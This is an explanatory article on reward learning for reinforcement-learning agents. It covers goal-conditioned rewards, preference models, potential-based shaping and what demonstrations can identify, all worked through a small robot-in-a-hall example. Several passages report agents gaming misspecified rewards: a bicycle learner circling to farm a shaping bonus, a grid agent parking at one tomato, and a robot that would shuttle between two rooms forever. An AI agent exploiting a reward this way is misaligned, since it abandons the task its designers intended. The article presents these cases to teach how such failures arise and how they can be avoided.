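# Goal-conditioned learned rewards: telling what people want from what they want it for

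## Rewards, values and goals, with a worked example

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to situations or actions according to how good they are in themselves. Engineers use reward functions to train robots and software agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that earn more reward. For many tasks nobody can write the rule by hand, so researchers have a program learn it, either from what people do or from which of two behaviours they prefer. The learned rule is meant to express what those people want, but their choices also depend on what they expect to happen next, so the rule can reflect their expectations as well.

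Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give a simple example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Alice has an AI assistant that learns her likes and dislikes by watching her choose, and it sees her pick vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike their taste but care about her health and believe they are better for it. Her choice fits both explanations, but the assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

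Liking the taste would be a terminal preference, meaning that Alice wants it as an end in itself. In the health story, the vegetables have only instrumental value, because they lead to something else she wants. Conflation occurs when a learned reward scores the means as if it were the end, and Marklund and colleagues argue that common reward learning methods tend to produce it. An example small enough to compute by hand helps show how.

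### A robot in a hall

A robot stands in a hall. "Left" takes it to a door and "right" takes it to a passage. "Forward" leads from the door into the kitchen and from the passage into the study, and the episode ends when the robot enters either room. At the door and in the passage, the robot can also "stay" or go "back" to the hall. Its goal is the kitchen. Entering the kitchen gives a reward of 1, and everything else, including entering the study, gives 0.

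The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out at length. It has these parts:

- A state s is a situation the agent can be in, such as "at the door".
- An action a is something it can do there, such as "forward".
- The dynamics P(s′ | s, a) give the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. In the hall each of these probabilities is 0 or 1.
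- The reward r(s, a) is the number the agent collects for that step. Some authors attach it to the state alone, or to the whole transition from s to s′.
- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward loses by coming one step later. Here γ = 0.9.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the transition and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on the route to that state (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). For the robot, being at the door is the same state whether it came straight from the hall or went through the passage first. A deeper assumption is that one number per step can express a goal at all. Murphy calls this the "reward hypothesis" and notes that its truth depends on what one means by goals and purposes.

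A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a state under a policy π is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards, with later rewards discounted:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from s and following π.

Written without the π, V(s) is the value under the best policy. It obeys Bellman's equation, which builds the value of a state out of the values of the states that can follow it:

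V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ], with the sum running over s′.

The expression in the square brackets is the action value Q(s, a): what the agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The advantage is the difference between the two, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). It measures how much worse an action is than the best action in the same state, so it is zero for the best action and negative for the rest. (Many textbooks also define an advantage relative to an arbitrary policy, and then it can be positive. In the chess illustration of *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, that version measures how much a move gains over the player's habit.)

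We find the values for the kitchen by working backwards. At the door, "forward" gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so V(door) = 1. Going left from the hall gives no reward but takes the robot to the door in one step, so V(hall) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the passage, "forward" would end the episode in the study with no reward, so the robot does best to turn round, and V(passage) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

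The action values follow in the same way. Going right from the hall earns nothing and leads to the passage, so Q(hall, right) = 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Going left is worth 0.9, so the advantage of "right" is 0.729 − 0.9 = −0.171. Going right is worth less because it adds two steps to the route. The table gives the other values, and its last column is for the case where the goal is the study.

| State | Action | Q, goal kitchen | Advantage, goal kitchen | Advantage, goal study |
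|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | left | 0.9 | 0 | −0.171 |
| Hall | right | 0.729 | −0.171 | 0 |
| Door | forward | 1 | 0 | −0.81 |
| Door | stay | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.081 |
| Door | back | 0.81 | −0.19 | 0 |
| Passage | forward | 0 | −0.81 | 0 |
| Passage | stay | 0.729 | −0.081 | −0.1 |
| Passage | back | 0.81 | 0 | −0.19 |

Only the step into the kitchen earns a reward, but every location on the floor plan has value because it can lead there. The door has a value of 1 although reaching it earns no reward, and it would lose that value if somebody bricked up the kitchen. The door plays the same role as the vegetables in Alice's second story.

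### The same rule for another goal

A goal-conditioned reward, r(s, a, g), also takes the goal g as an input, so one function covers many tasks. The simplest version gives a reward only when the agent achieves the goal. For the hall, r(s, a, g) = 1 if action a takes the robot from s into room g, and 0 otherwise.

Now let the goal be the study. The door and the passage swap values, so the passage is worth 1 and the door 0.81, while the hall stays at 0.9. All eight advantages in the table change, but the rule "entering the goal room gives a reward of 1" stays the same. Stating that rule doesn't require knowing the floor plan, but working out the values does. Schroecker and Isbell (2020) show in *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that, for rewards of this kind, value (the long-term expected reward) is proportional to the discounted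 likelihood of achieving the goal.

Adding the goal as an input is therefore risky as well as convenient. A function that takes both the state and the goal has the inputs it needs to store either the short rule or the forecast, which returns 1 at the door when the goal is the kitchen and 0.81 at the door when the goal is the study. A file labelled "reward model" might contain either.

The pure form is often awkward in practice because the agent receives only zeros until it happens to succeed. Murphy describes a denser alternative that scores how similar the current state is to the goal, for example by comparing numerical summaries of a camera image and a sentence. One such system, MineCLIP, was trained on a large collection of videos paired with text. It takes the last few frames of play in the video game Minecraft and a goal in words, such as shearing a sheep for wool, and returns a score.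 Such a score may well start to rise before the goal is met, in which case it partly measures value as well as reward.

As well as a goal, a reward can take a context as input, such as an instruction, a prompt, the identity of a user or the type of environment. Here, "context" means any input to the reward other than the goal and the step itself. The literature uses the word in several ways. In a "contextual MDP", for instance, the context is a hidden parameter that can change the dynamics as well as the rewards, as when a video game generates a new level for each episode.

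### Learning the rule from people

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) trace the method to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell and compare it with a branch of econometrics that independently developed much the same mathematics. Economists wanted to predict responses to untried policies, such as a lower tax on new cars in Denmark, while computer scientists wanted to train machines for tasks whose reward they could not write down. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended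 routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

To infer anything from behaviour, a method needs an assumption about how behaviour relates to reward. Methods usually assume that the person acts nearly optimally. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that this is a serious limitation when the person is still learning the environment. For example, a visitor who turns right in the hall while looking for the kitchen produces the same record as someone who turns right because they like passages.

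The other common source of data is comparison. A person looks at two short clips of behaviour and picks one. To turn such picks into a reward, most methods use a model that statisticians know as Bradley–Terry. Let R(h) be the sum of the rewards along clip h. The model sets the probability that the person picks h over h′ at

P(h over h′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(h) − R(h′))).

When the sums are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as the gap between them grows. The learning program then adjusts the rewards to make the observed picks as likely as possible under this formula.

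In the hall example, suppose the goal is the kitchen. One clip shows the robot going forward from the door into the kitchen, for a sum of 1, and the other shows it staying at the door, for a sum of 0. The model predicts that people pick the first clip 73 per cent of the time. In a second pair, both clips start in the hall and last one step, one going left and the other going right. Neither step earns a reward, so with the true reward the model predicts an even split. But a person who knows the building and has the kitchen in mind will surely favour "left", because the door is the better place to be. The formula has no term for where a clip leads, so the program can fit these picks only by raising the reward for going left. The learned reward then includes a fact about the floor plan.

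Something like this happens in experiments. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a grid world in which an agent should water tomatoes and the true reward function rewards only the first visit to each plant. Over repeated rounds of learning from human-style preferences, a program learned a reward function that rewarded every arrival at a square with a tomato, so the agent's best response was to stay at one tomato. The paper interprets this as a confusion of instrumental with terminal goals that persisted even with a large set of preferences. It is not quite a pure example of that confusion, since the learned reward also failed to distinguish a first visit from a second, but it shows the worrying behaviour, in which the agent stops at an intermediate step and does not finish the task.

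### Adding hints that cancel

People also put value into rewards on purpose. A robot that starts with no knowledge of the hall earns nothing until it happens to reach the kitchen, which could take a very long time in a bigger building. Designers therefore add bonuses for progress, a practice called reward shaping. This can go badly wrong, as in an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm that Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A program learning to steer a bicycle earned a reward for driving towards a target but received no penalty for driving away, so it rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point.

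We can reproduce the bicycle example in the hall by adding a bonus of 0.45 each time the robot moves from the hall to the door. Going straight to the kitchen now yields 0.45 + 0.9 = 1.35. Shuttling between the hall and the door forever yields 0.45 on every second step, for a discounted total of 0.45 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.37, so the best policy is now never to enter the kitchen.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids this. Attach a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state, and add to the reward of every transition the term

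F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the door has a potential of 0.5 and every other state has a potential of 0. Moving from the hall to the door then adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the reward, the same bonus as before. Leaving the door in any direction subtracts 0.5, which is discounted to 0.45 because it happens one step later, so the round trip adds nothing. If the robot stays at the door, each extra step there subtracts 0.05, and the discounted total is still zero once it leaves.

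The proof for the general case takes one line of algebra. Along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_T the discounted shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The terms γΦ(s₁) and −γΦ(s₁) cancel, as do γ²Φ(s₂) and −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on along the path, leaving γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The term γ^T Φ(s_T) goes to zero on an endless path if the potentials are bounded, and it is zero on a path that ends in a state with zero potential. The term −Φ(s₀) depends only on the starting state, which the agent did not choose. Shaping therefore changes the total for every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out that this holds for any dynamics, since the argument doesn't depend on them.

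The condition on final states is needed to keep shaping from changing which policy is best. If the study had a potential of 2, going right and then forward from the hall would end with an extra 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 that no later step cancels, and the robot would prefer the study to the kitchen. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) separates this condition from the original theorem and credits it to later work by Marek Grześ. The paper also explains that no policy can gain by looping because the discounted sum of shaping rewards comes down to the same end terms for every policy. This corrects a common explanation that loops earn no shaping reward, since single steps around a loop can earn plenty.

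Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than adding a potential-based bonus or rescaling by a positive factor may make a worse policy optimal. A bonus of another form can be harmless in a particular building, but only the potential form is safe in every building.

Shaping lowers both Q(s, a) and V(s) by Φ(s), so the advantage, which is their difference, does not change. Klassen shows this by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of Bellman's equation, which gives the Bellman equation of the shaped problem. Ng and colleagues had already singled out Φ = V, the value function itself, as a potential that makes learning easy, because every state's value in the shaped problem becomes zero. With this potential and the kitchen as the goal, the shaped reward for going right from the hall is 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171,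 and for going forward from the door it is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. These are the advantages in the table, and all eight entries match. A reward made up entirely of advantages, every one of which depends on the floor plan, therefore has the same best behaviour as the bare rule about the kitchen. Someone who saw only the behaviour could not tell which of the two rewards had produced it, even though they would reach very different conclusions about what people want if they read those conclusions off the rewards' numbers.

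None of this guarantees that an agent learns quickly or safely. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, ran 160 training runs on two small navigation tasks, with an agent that saw only the squares near it. In the task with lava, a potential based on the length of the shortest open path sped up learning. A potential based on straight-line distance brought no clear gain, and more than twice as many of the agents' early attempts ended in the lava. Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted these deaths from the rule about final states. Their potentials were negative away from the goal, but lava ended the episode at a potential of zero. Halfway along the route, stepping into lava therefore earned a bonus of about 0.5, against about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The bonus cancels over the whole episode, and lava is never the best choice, but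 an agent early in its training has not yet learned to look that far ahead. In 20 of the runs, the agents received a bonus for progress that did not have the potential form, and none of them learned the task.

Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for simple learners that keep a table of action values, shaping with Φ has the same effect as using Φ as the learner's first guess at the values, as long as it picks actions by comparing them within a state. A potential is therefore a hint about value, and it does no harm in the reward because it enters as a difference. If the robot instead received the value of the door each time it was there, and lost nothing when it left, it would have the same problem as the bicycle.

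### What to ask of a learned reward

If a program has learned a reward function for the hall from people on their way to the kitchen, what that function can be used for depends on the answers to three questions.

People who know the building go left and then forward. Both the bare rule about the kitchen and the table of advantages make this the best behaviour, so even unlimited recordings of perfect walks cannot distinguish them. A reward is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) compares the ambiguity that a data source leaves with the ambiguity that an application can tolerate. Either reward is good enough if the robot only has to reach this kitchen in this building.

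A program can safely optimise exact advantages, by the argument about potentials. Learned numbers are never exact, though, and a small error adds up when the robot can repeat the step that carries it. If an error raises the entry for "stay" at the door from −0.1 to 0.01, standing there for ever is worth 0.1, while entering the kitchen is worth 0. The bare rule has the same problem. If the same error of 0.11 raises its entry for "stay" at the door from 0 to 0.11, standing there for ever is worth 1.1, while entering the kitchen is worth 1.

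Suppose builders swap the two rooms, so that "forward" from the door now leads into the study. A reward of 1 for entering the kitchen is still correct, and a robot trained on it there will learn to go right. But a robot that follows the old table of advantages unchanged will go left and then forward, into the study.

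## What demonstrations can identify

A person who always takes the best step shows an observer only which step that is. This reveals very little about the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a constant reward, under which every action is equally good, fits any such behaviour. People who sometimes take a worse step reveal more, because the worse a step is, the less often they take it. The theory therefore usually assumes an expert who occasionally takes a worse step. It also assumes that the observer has unlimited recordings, enough to know every choice probability exactly.

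The standard assumption is softmax choice. In state s, the expert takes action a with probability

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/λ),

where the sum runs over every action b available in s. The temperature λ sets how erratic the expert is. As λ shrinks to zero the expert always takes the best action, and as λ grows the choices become random.

Economists and computer scientists justify this formula differently. In the economists' version, set out by Rawat and Rust, people always choose what is best for them, but they have passing likes and dislikes that the observer cannot see. In the machine-learning version, the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models produce the same recordings when the hidden likes and dislikes follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. Apart from any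 uncertainty about the reward, demonstrations therefore cannot reveal whether the person is fickle or likes variety.

### The rewards that fit

For softmax choice, the value function is the soft value V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, b)/λ), which is slightly larger than the largest Q in the state. As before, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], where E averages over the possible next states s′. For people heading for the kitchen with λ = 0.05, the soft value is 1.01 at the door, 0.91 in the hall and 0.83 in the passage, close to the 1, 0.9 and 0.81 of a perfect walker.

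With this definition the softmax formula shrinks to λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), so the logarithm of a choice probability is an advantage. Now replace Q by reward plus future value and solve for the reward. In units where λ = 1,

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

(In other units, λ multiplies the logarithm.) We get π from the recordings and the probabilities of s′ from the floor plan, but nothing determines v. Cao and colleagues prove that v can be any function, and that each choice of v gives exactly one reward.

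For any v, if r is defined by the formula, then the sum of exp(r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)]) over the actions equals the sum of π(a | s) exp(v(s)), which is exp(v(s)) because the probabilities add up to 1. So v satisfies the equation that defines the soft value for this reward. That equation has only one solution, so v is the soft value function, and the corresponding softmax policy is the π in the recordings.

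Economists got there first. Kang credits a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar and also points to work by Rust from 1994.

The formula describes the identified set, meaning all the rewards consistent with unlimited data of this kind. With n states and k actions in each, the reward has nk entries, but the choice probabilities supply only n(k − 1) independent facts because they must add up to 1 in each state. That leaves n free numbers, one for each state. The hall example has eight entries and five independent facts (one in the hall, two at the door and two in the passage), so three numbers remain free.

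Any two rewards in the set differ by w(s) − γE[w(s′)] for some function w. This difference is potential-based shaping with the sign reversed. In the table, h, d and p are the values of w in the hall, at the door and in the passage, and w is zero after the episode ends.

| State | Action | Share of choices | All rewards that fit | Reward for the kitchen | Reward for the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
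| Hall | left | 96.2% | h − 0.9d | 0 | 0.9 |
| Hall | right | 3.8% | h − 0.9p | 0 | 0 |
| Door | forward | 84.5% | 1 + d | 1 | 0 |
| Door | stay | 13.3% | 0.1d | 0 | −0.1 |
| Door | back | 2.2% | d − 0.9h | 0 | −1 |
| Passage | forward | 1 in 16 million | p | 0 | 0 |
| Passage | stay | 19.0% | 0.1p | 0 | 0 |
| Passage | back | 81.0% | p − 0.9h | 0 | 0 |

Setting h, d and p to zero gives the bare rule about the kitchen. Setting them to −0.9, −1 and −0.81 gives the advantages from the table in the previous section. The last column sets d to −1 and the other two to zero, which describes someone who enjoys arriving at the door, hates turning back from it, and gets nothing from the kitchen. This person makes every choice exactly as often as someone who wants the kitchen. Demonstrations from an erratic expert therefore rule out many rewards, but not one that treats the door as the goal and the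 kitchen as worthless.

The row for going forward from the passage shows why the word "unlimited" matters. To estimate that entry, an observer would have to wait for something that happens about once in every 16 million choices made there.

### Why the future stays mixed in

Demonstrations do fix something exactly. People in the hall go left 25 times as often as right, so Q(hall, left) exceeds Q(hall, right) by 0.05 × log 25, or 0.16. Written out, that gap is

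r(hall, left) − r(hall, right) + 0.9 × (V(door) − V(passage)) = 0.16.

Walking left may be more pleasant than walking right by 0.16, or the two steps may feel the same and the door may be a better place to be than the passage by 0.18. The data determine the total difference between the two actions, but not how much of it comes from the step itself and how much from where the step leads. The same is true for every pair of actions in every state.

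A program that returns one reward from the set must choose how to divide the sum. The simplest way is to set v to zero everywhere, which makes the reward equal to log π. This treats the expert as someone who never looks ahead and takes each step because that step is enjoyable. Cao and colleagues argue that many IRL methods tacitly make this assumption. If the expert does look ahead, every entry of the resulting reward contains future value.

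### One unknown function for each goal

Suppose now that some people in the building want the kitchen and others want the study, and the observer knows which is which. It would be natural to hope that more goals mean more evidence. If the reward may differ freely from goal to goal, however, the whole derivation applies to each goal separately:

r(s, a, g) = log π(a | s, g) + v_g(s) − γE[v_g(s′)].

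Each goal g has its own unknown function v_g. Recordings of people heading for the study add five facts about choices but also eight reward entries, so the count of free numbers rises from three to six. Each further goal in the same building adds three more, so ten goals would leave thirty.

The recordings also don't require the functions v_g to resemble each other. A learned reward could follow the bare rule when the goal is the kitchen and consist entirely of advantages when the goal is the study. A robot trained on it would still go to the right room both times, so testing its behaviour in this building would not reveal the problem.

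The count changes only if something links the goals or fixes v_g from outside. One way to do this is to limit what the reward can take as input, which a separate section covers. The other ways are to add a known reward, a preference for simple rewards, or a second environment.

### An action whose reward is known

Econometricians usually name one action in every state and declare its reward in advance. Kang's example is a well-known study by Rust of when to replace the engines of buses, where "replace the engine" plays this role because its cost is part of the model's specification. If the named action a* has a reward of zero, the formula for the identified set becomes an equation for the value alone:

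V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − λ log π(a* | s), with s′ the state that follows a*.

It has one solution, and once V is known the formula returns all the other rewards.

Suppose we know that staying put at the door earns nothing. Staying leads back to the door, so V(door) = 0.9 V(door) − 0.05 × log 0.133, which gives V(door) = 1.01. The reward for going forward is then 0.05 × log 0.845 + 1.01 = 1, which is the correct value. Doing the same in the passage, and taking "right" as the action that earns nothing in the hall, recovers the bare rule in full. For a goal-conditioned reward, the observer needs these known rewards for every goal, but a general principle such as "standing still is worth nothing whatever you are looking for" can supply many of them at once.

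Kang describes the named action as a normalisation rather than a restriction, because for any softmax behaviour in the building, some reward with that entry set to zero will match it. That is fair if the reward only has to reproduce the behaviour, but it can be badly wrong as a claim about what people want. If standing at the door has a reward of −0.05 because there is a draught, and the analyst sets it to zero, the inferred value of the door is too high by 0.5. The kitchen then appears to be worth 1.5 when it is worth 1. The error grows tenfold because the equation counts it again at every future step, with a discount factor of 0.9, and 1/(1 − 0.9) is 10.

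### A preference for simple rewards

Another approach is to search the identified set for its simplest member. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks that end after a fixed number of steps and in which the reward may change over time. The ambiguity is worse in these tasks, because v can vary with the time step as well as the state.

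One of Shehab and colleagues' methods finds the reward that changes least often. It works backwards from the end of the task, extending one constant reward over as long an interval as the behaviour allows and starting a new interval when no constant reward fits. They prove that this method finds the smallest possible number of changes and runs in a reasonable time. Their other method assumes that the reward at every moment combines the same few underlying features in varying proportions. Finding the smallest number of features means minimising the rank of a matrix, which is hard in general, so they use standard approximations.

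In the hall, a similar preference for simplicity would choose the reward with the fewest non-zero entries. That is the bare rule, which has one, while the reward for the door has three and the table of advantages has five. Simplicity gives the right answer here because the person happens to have simple wants.

A person might value the kitchen at 1 and dislike walking and waiting, with a penalty of 0.1 for each step that doesn't end the episode. Seven of the eight entries in this person's reward are then non-zero. Adding w = 1 in all three places cancels the six penalties and leaves a simpler reward of 2 for entering the kitchen and 1 for entering the study. Both rewards fit the recordings perfectly, so a program that prefers simpler rewards would choose the second and wrongly assign value to the study.

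### The same wants in two buildings

Both of these methods add an assumption about the reward, whereas watching people with the same wants in two different buildings adds data. If a step has the same reward in both buildings but leads to different places, any difference in how often people take it must come from the rewards they expect afterward.

A very small case shows the mechanism. The kitchen and the study are locked, the passage is removed, and a person can move between the hall and the door forever, with "stay" and "move" as the only actions. Every move works in building one, but in building two the way through is stiff, so half of all moves fail and leave the person where they were. The reward for each action in each place is the same in both buildings, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9.

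Staying in the hall has log probability r(hall, stay) − 0.1V₁(hall) in building one and r(hall, stay) − 0.1V₂(hall) in building two. Subtracting one from the other removes the reward and lets us calculate how much the hall's value differs between the buildings. We can do the same for the door. We then subtract the log probabilities of trying to move from the hall, which removes the reward again. Once we account for the differences already found, the only unknown left is 0.45 × (V₁(door) − V₁(hall)), so the data determine it. This gives us how much better the door is than the hall, which we could not learn from a single building. Only a constant added to every value, and a corresponding constant added to every reward, remains undetermined.

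Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test for any pair of environments. For each action a, let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ be the tables of transition probabilities in the two environments, with a row for the current state and a column for the next. Build the block

[ I − γ₁T¹ₐ , I − γ₂T²ₐ ],

where I is the identity matrix, and stack the blocks for all the actions on top of each other. Unlimited demonstrations from both environments identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

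The rank is the number of independent equations for the 2|S| unknown values, and a rank of 2|S| − 1 leaves only the constant undetermined. In the small case there are four unknown values and the rank is 3, so the test succeeds. If the second building were a copy of the first, the rank would be 2 and the gap between the door and the hall would also be undetermined. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) interprets this failure as the case where shaping with one potential in the first environment and another in the second produces the same reward.

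The matrix contains only dynamics and discount factors, so nobody has to know the reward to run the test. A single check covers every goal, although people must demonstrate each goal in both buildings. The reward must also stay the same. Swapping the kitchen and the study would violate this condition when the reward depends on the state and action, because "forward" at the door would earn 1 before the swap and 0 after it.

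Observing people with different levels of patience can serve the same purpose as observing people in different buildings. Suppose two visitors to the original hall want the same things, but one has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.5. Their frequencies of going forward at the door fix V₁(door) − V₂(door), since the episode ends there and no future value enters. Their frequencies of staying fix 0.1V₁(door) − 0.5V₂(door). These two equations determine both values at the door, and the same reasoning works for the passage and then the hall. In this example even the constant is determined, because the value after the end of an episode is zero. An observer who knows both discount factors can therefore recover all eight rewards exactly, though in practice a stranger's discount factor is hard to know.

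In simulations, the rank condition is often easy to meet. Rolland and colleagues drew 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair met the condition. Two versions of a 100-square grid also met it together, with moves going astray with probability 0.2 in one version and 0.4 in the other.

Passing the test does not guarantee a good estimate from limited data. If only one move in a hundred fails in the stiff building, the 0.45 in the small case becomes 0.009. Recovering the gap between the door and the hall then means dividing by 0.009, which multiplies any error in the measured log probabilities by about 110. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that the equations must be well conditioned as well as solvable, and Rolland and colleagues give a stricter version of the test for estimated transition probabilities.

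### What no number of buildings can settle

An observer cannot identify some rewards, however many environments they try. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any problem with an exogenous variable, one that changes independently of what the person does, such as the weather. A person may love sunshine, but they cannot bring it about, so adding any bonus for sunny days to their reward would not change their choices.

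A goal that stays fixed throughout an episode also fits this definition, since no action changes it. So even demonstrations from two well-chosen buildings leave at least one constant per goal undetermined in a goal-conditioned reward for an endless task. They might show in detail how someone pursues each goal without showing which goal the person would prefer.

Knowing the form of the reward can make it identifiable in such cases. Rolland and colleagues test a model from finance in which a firm decides how much to invest while its productivity drifts up and down by itself. The model has 400 states, so the condition requires a rank of 799, but the actual rank is 552. If the analyst knows that the reward is a weighted sum of sales, the remaining capital stock and new investment, only the three weights are unknown. The corresponding condition then holds, and the data determine the weights exactly.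 The later section on new conditions covers the separate, milder question of whether a partly identified reward would still train good behaviour elsewhere.

### Recovering value first and reward last

Most IRL programs alternate between guessing a reward and training a policy on it, which is slow. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this loop by following the algebra above in order, recovering Q, then the missing function of the state, and then the reward.

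The method is for continuous actions, such as the angle of a robot's joint. It begins with a diffusion policy, a neural network that learns to produce expert-like actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. In doing so, the network also learns which small change to an action would make it more typical of the expert. This change is given by the slope of log π(a | s) with respect to the action. Up to a known correction for a reference policy, log π is proportional to Q(s, a) − V(s). V(s) doesn't depend on the action, so the slope of log π gives the slope of Q. The program fits a second network to these slopes, and also requires the expert's action to score higher than slightly altered versions of it. A third network then estimates the soft value for this Q.

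A slope says nothing about height. Chen and colleagues prove that even perfect slopes leave the estimate short of the true Q by some unknown offset b(s), one number for each state. This is the free function v again. For any proposed offset the program can compute the reward that it implies,

Q(s, a) + b(s) − γ(V(s′) + b(s′)),

and it chooses the offset that keeps the squares of these implied rewards small, with a further penalty on large offsets. It also requires a value of zero in states where the task is over. After re-estimating the value with the offset included, the program fits the final reward network to the difference between Q and the discounted next value.

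A preference for small numbers, together with the zero at the end, therefore fixes the offset. The demonstrations give no reason to prefer small rewards over large ones. In the hall example, if all eight steps count equally and we leave out the penalty on the offset itself, the member of the identified set with the smallest sum of squares gives only 0.34 for entering the kitchen, 0.11 for going left from the hall, 0.13 for turning back from the passage, and −0.21 for going right. Squaring penalises one large reward more than several small ones, so the method takes most of the kitchen's reward and spreads it along the route. The conflation results directly from the rule for choosing the offset.

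Chen and colleagues report that across six simulated tasks, including mazes, a kitchen robot and a robotic hand, the recovered reward had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true one, compared with 0.69 for the best of eight rival methods. In most tasks, training took well under half as long as it did with the fastest rival.

They also found that leaving out the offset made the results worse throughout. This is a little surprising, because with an exact Q and V the omission would amount to potential-based shaping, which leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The cause could be errors in the estimates, the lack of anything holding the value at zero when the task ends, as shaping requires, or both. The offset may well be useful, but the drop in performance is not evidence that the program has correctly separated reward from future value.

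### When nobody knows how the expert plans

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the expert turns wants into actions, which includes softmax choice, a known discount factor and a correct picture of the building. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what the observer can still identify without this assumption. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, which can be any rule that maps a reward to a policy. The observer sees only the policy p(R).

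Then any reward at all fits any behaviour. The proof takes one line: let the planner be the rule that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. For a perfect walker who goes left and then forward into the kitchen, all of these pairs fit:

- a competent planner and a reward for the kitchen;
- a planner that follows a fixed script, and a reward of zero for everything;
- a greedy planner that looks only one step ahead, and a reward of 1 for whichever step the person takes;
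- a planner that always does the worst thing it can, and a reward of −1 for entering the kitchen.

The greedy pair closely resembles the reward with v set to zero. If we also let the discount factor vary, a far-sighted person who wants to reach the kitchen and a short-sighted person who enjoys each step towards it are two different planners with two different rewards.

Scientists often break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner-reward pair, and they show that choosing the simplest pair doesn't help. Once a program can produce the policy, a few more symbols can turn that policy into a script the person follows, or into a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. A realistic account of a person needs much more detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways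 what they will pay for chocolate as opposed to wine. So the absurd explanations are among the shortest, and the realistic one very probably is not. Reversing both planner and reward also adds almost no length, so choosing by simplicity can't even distinguish what a person wants from what they want to avoid.

Demonstrations in a second building don't help either unless we know how the person plans, in which case the change of dynamics separates reward from value. Otherwise, the behavior in both buildings could come from a fixed script or from a planner that always chooses the worst actions for its reward.

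The proof is sound, so the question is how much one has to assume to avoid its conclusion. Armstrong and Mindermann call the result "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and where they are being foolish, and they often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, with enough data, will be sufficient.

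They also suggest examining the reasoning behind a decision. In their example, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is better. These opposite rewards lead to the same action through different reasoning, so an observer who could follow the reasoning could tell them apart, provided the observer interpreted its parts correctly.

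Modest assumptions about a system's competence allow some predictions from its behaviour, but only limited ones. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an AI system chooses what it expects to work best and correctly predicts the effects of its actions where it was observed. From this, the paper derives limits on what the system could do in a changed environment. In one example, a system chooses between two treatments for patients who have started taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure. The system's past behaviour narrows the range of its possible preferences between the treatments, but rules out neither choice. Here the utility is already observed and the uncertainty is about the system's beliefs, so an observer who must also infer the reward can conclude even less.

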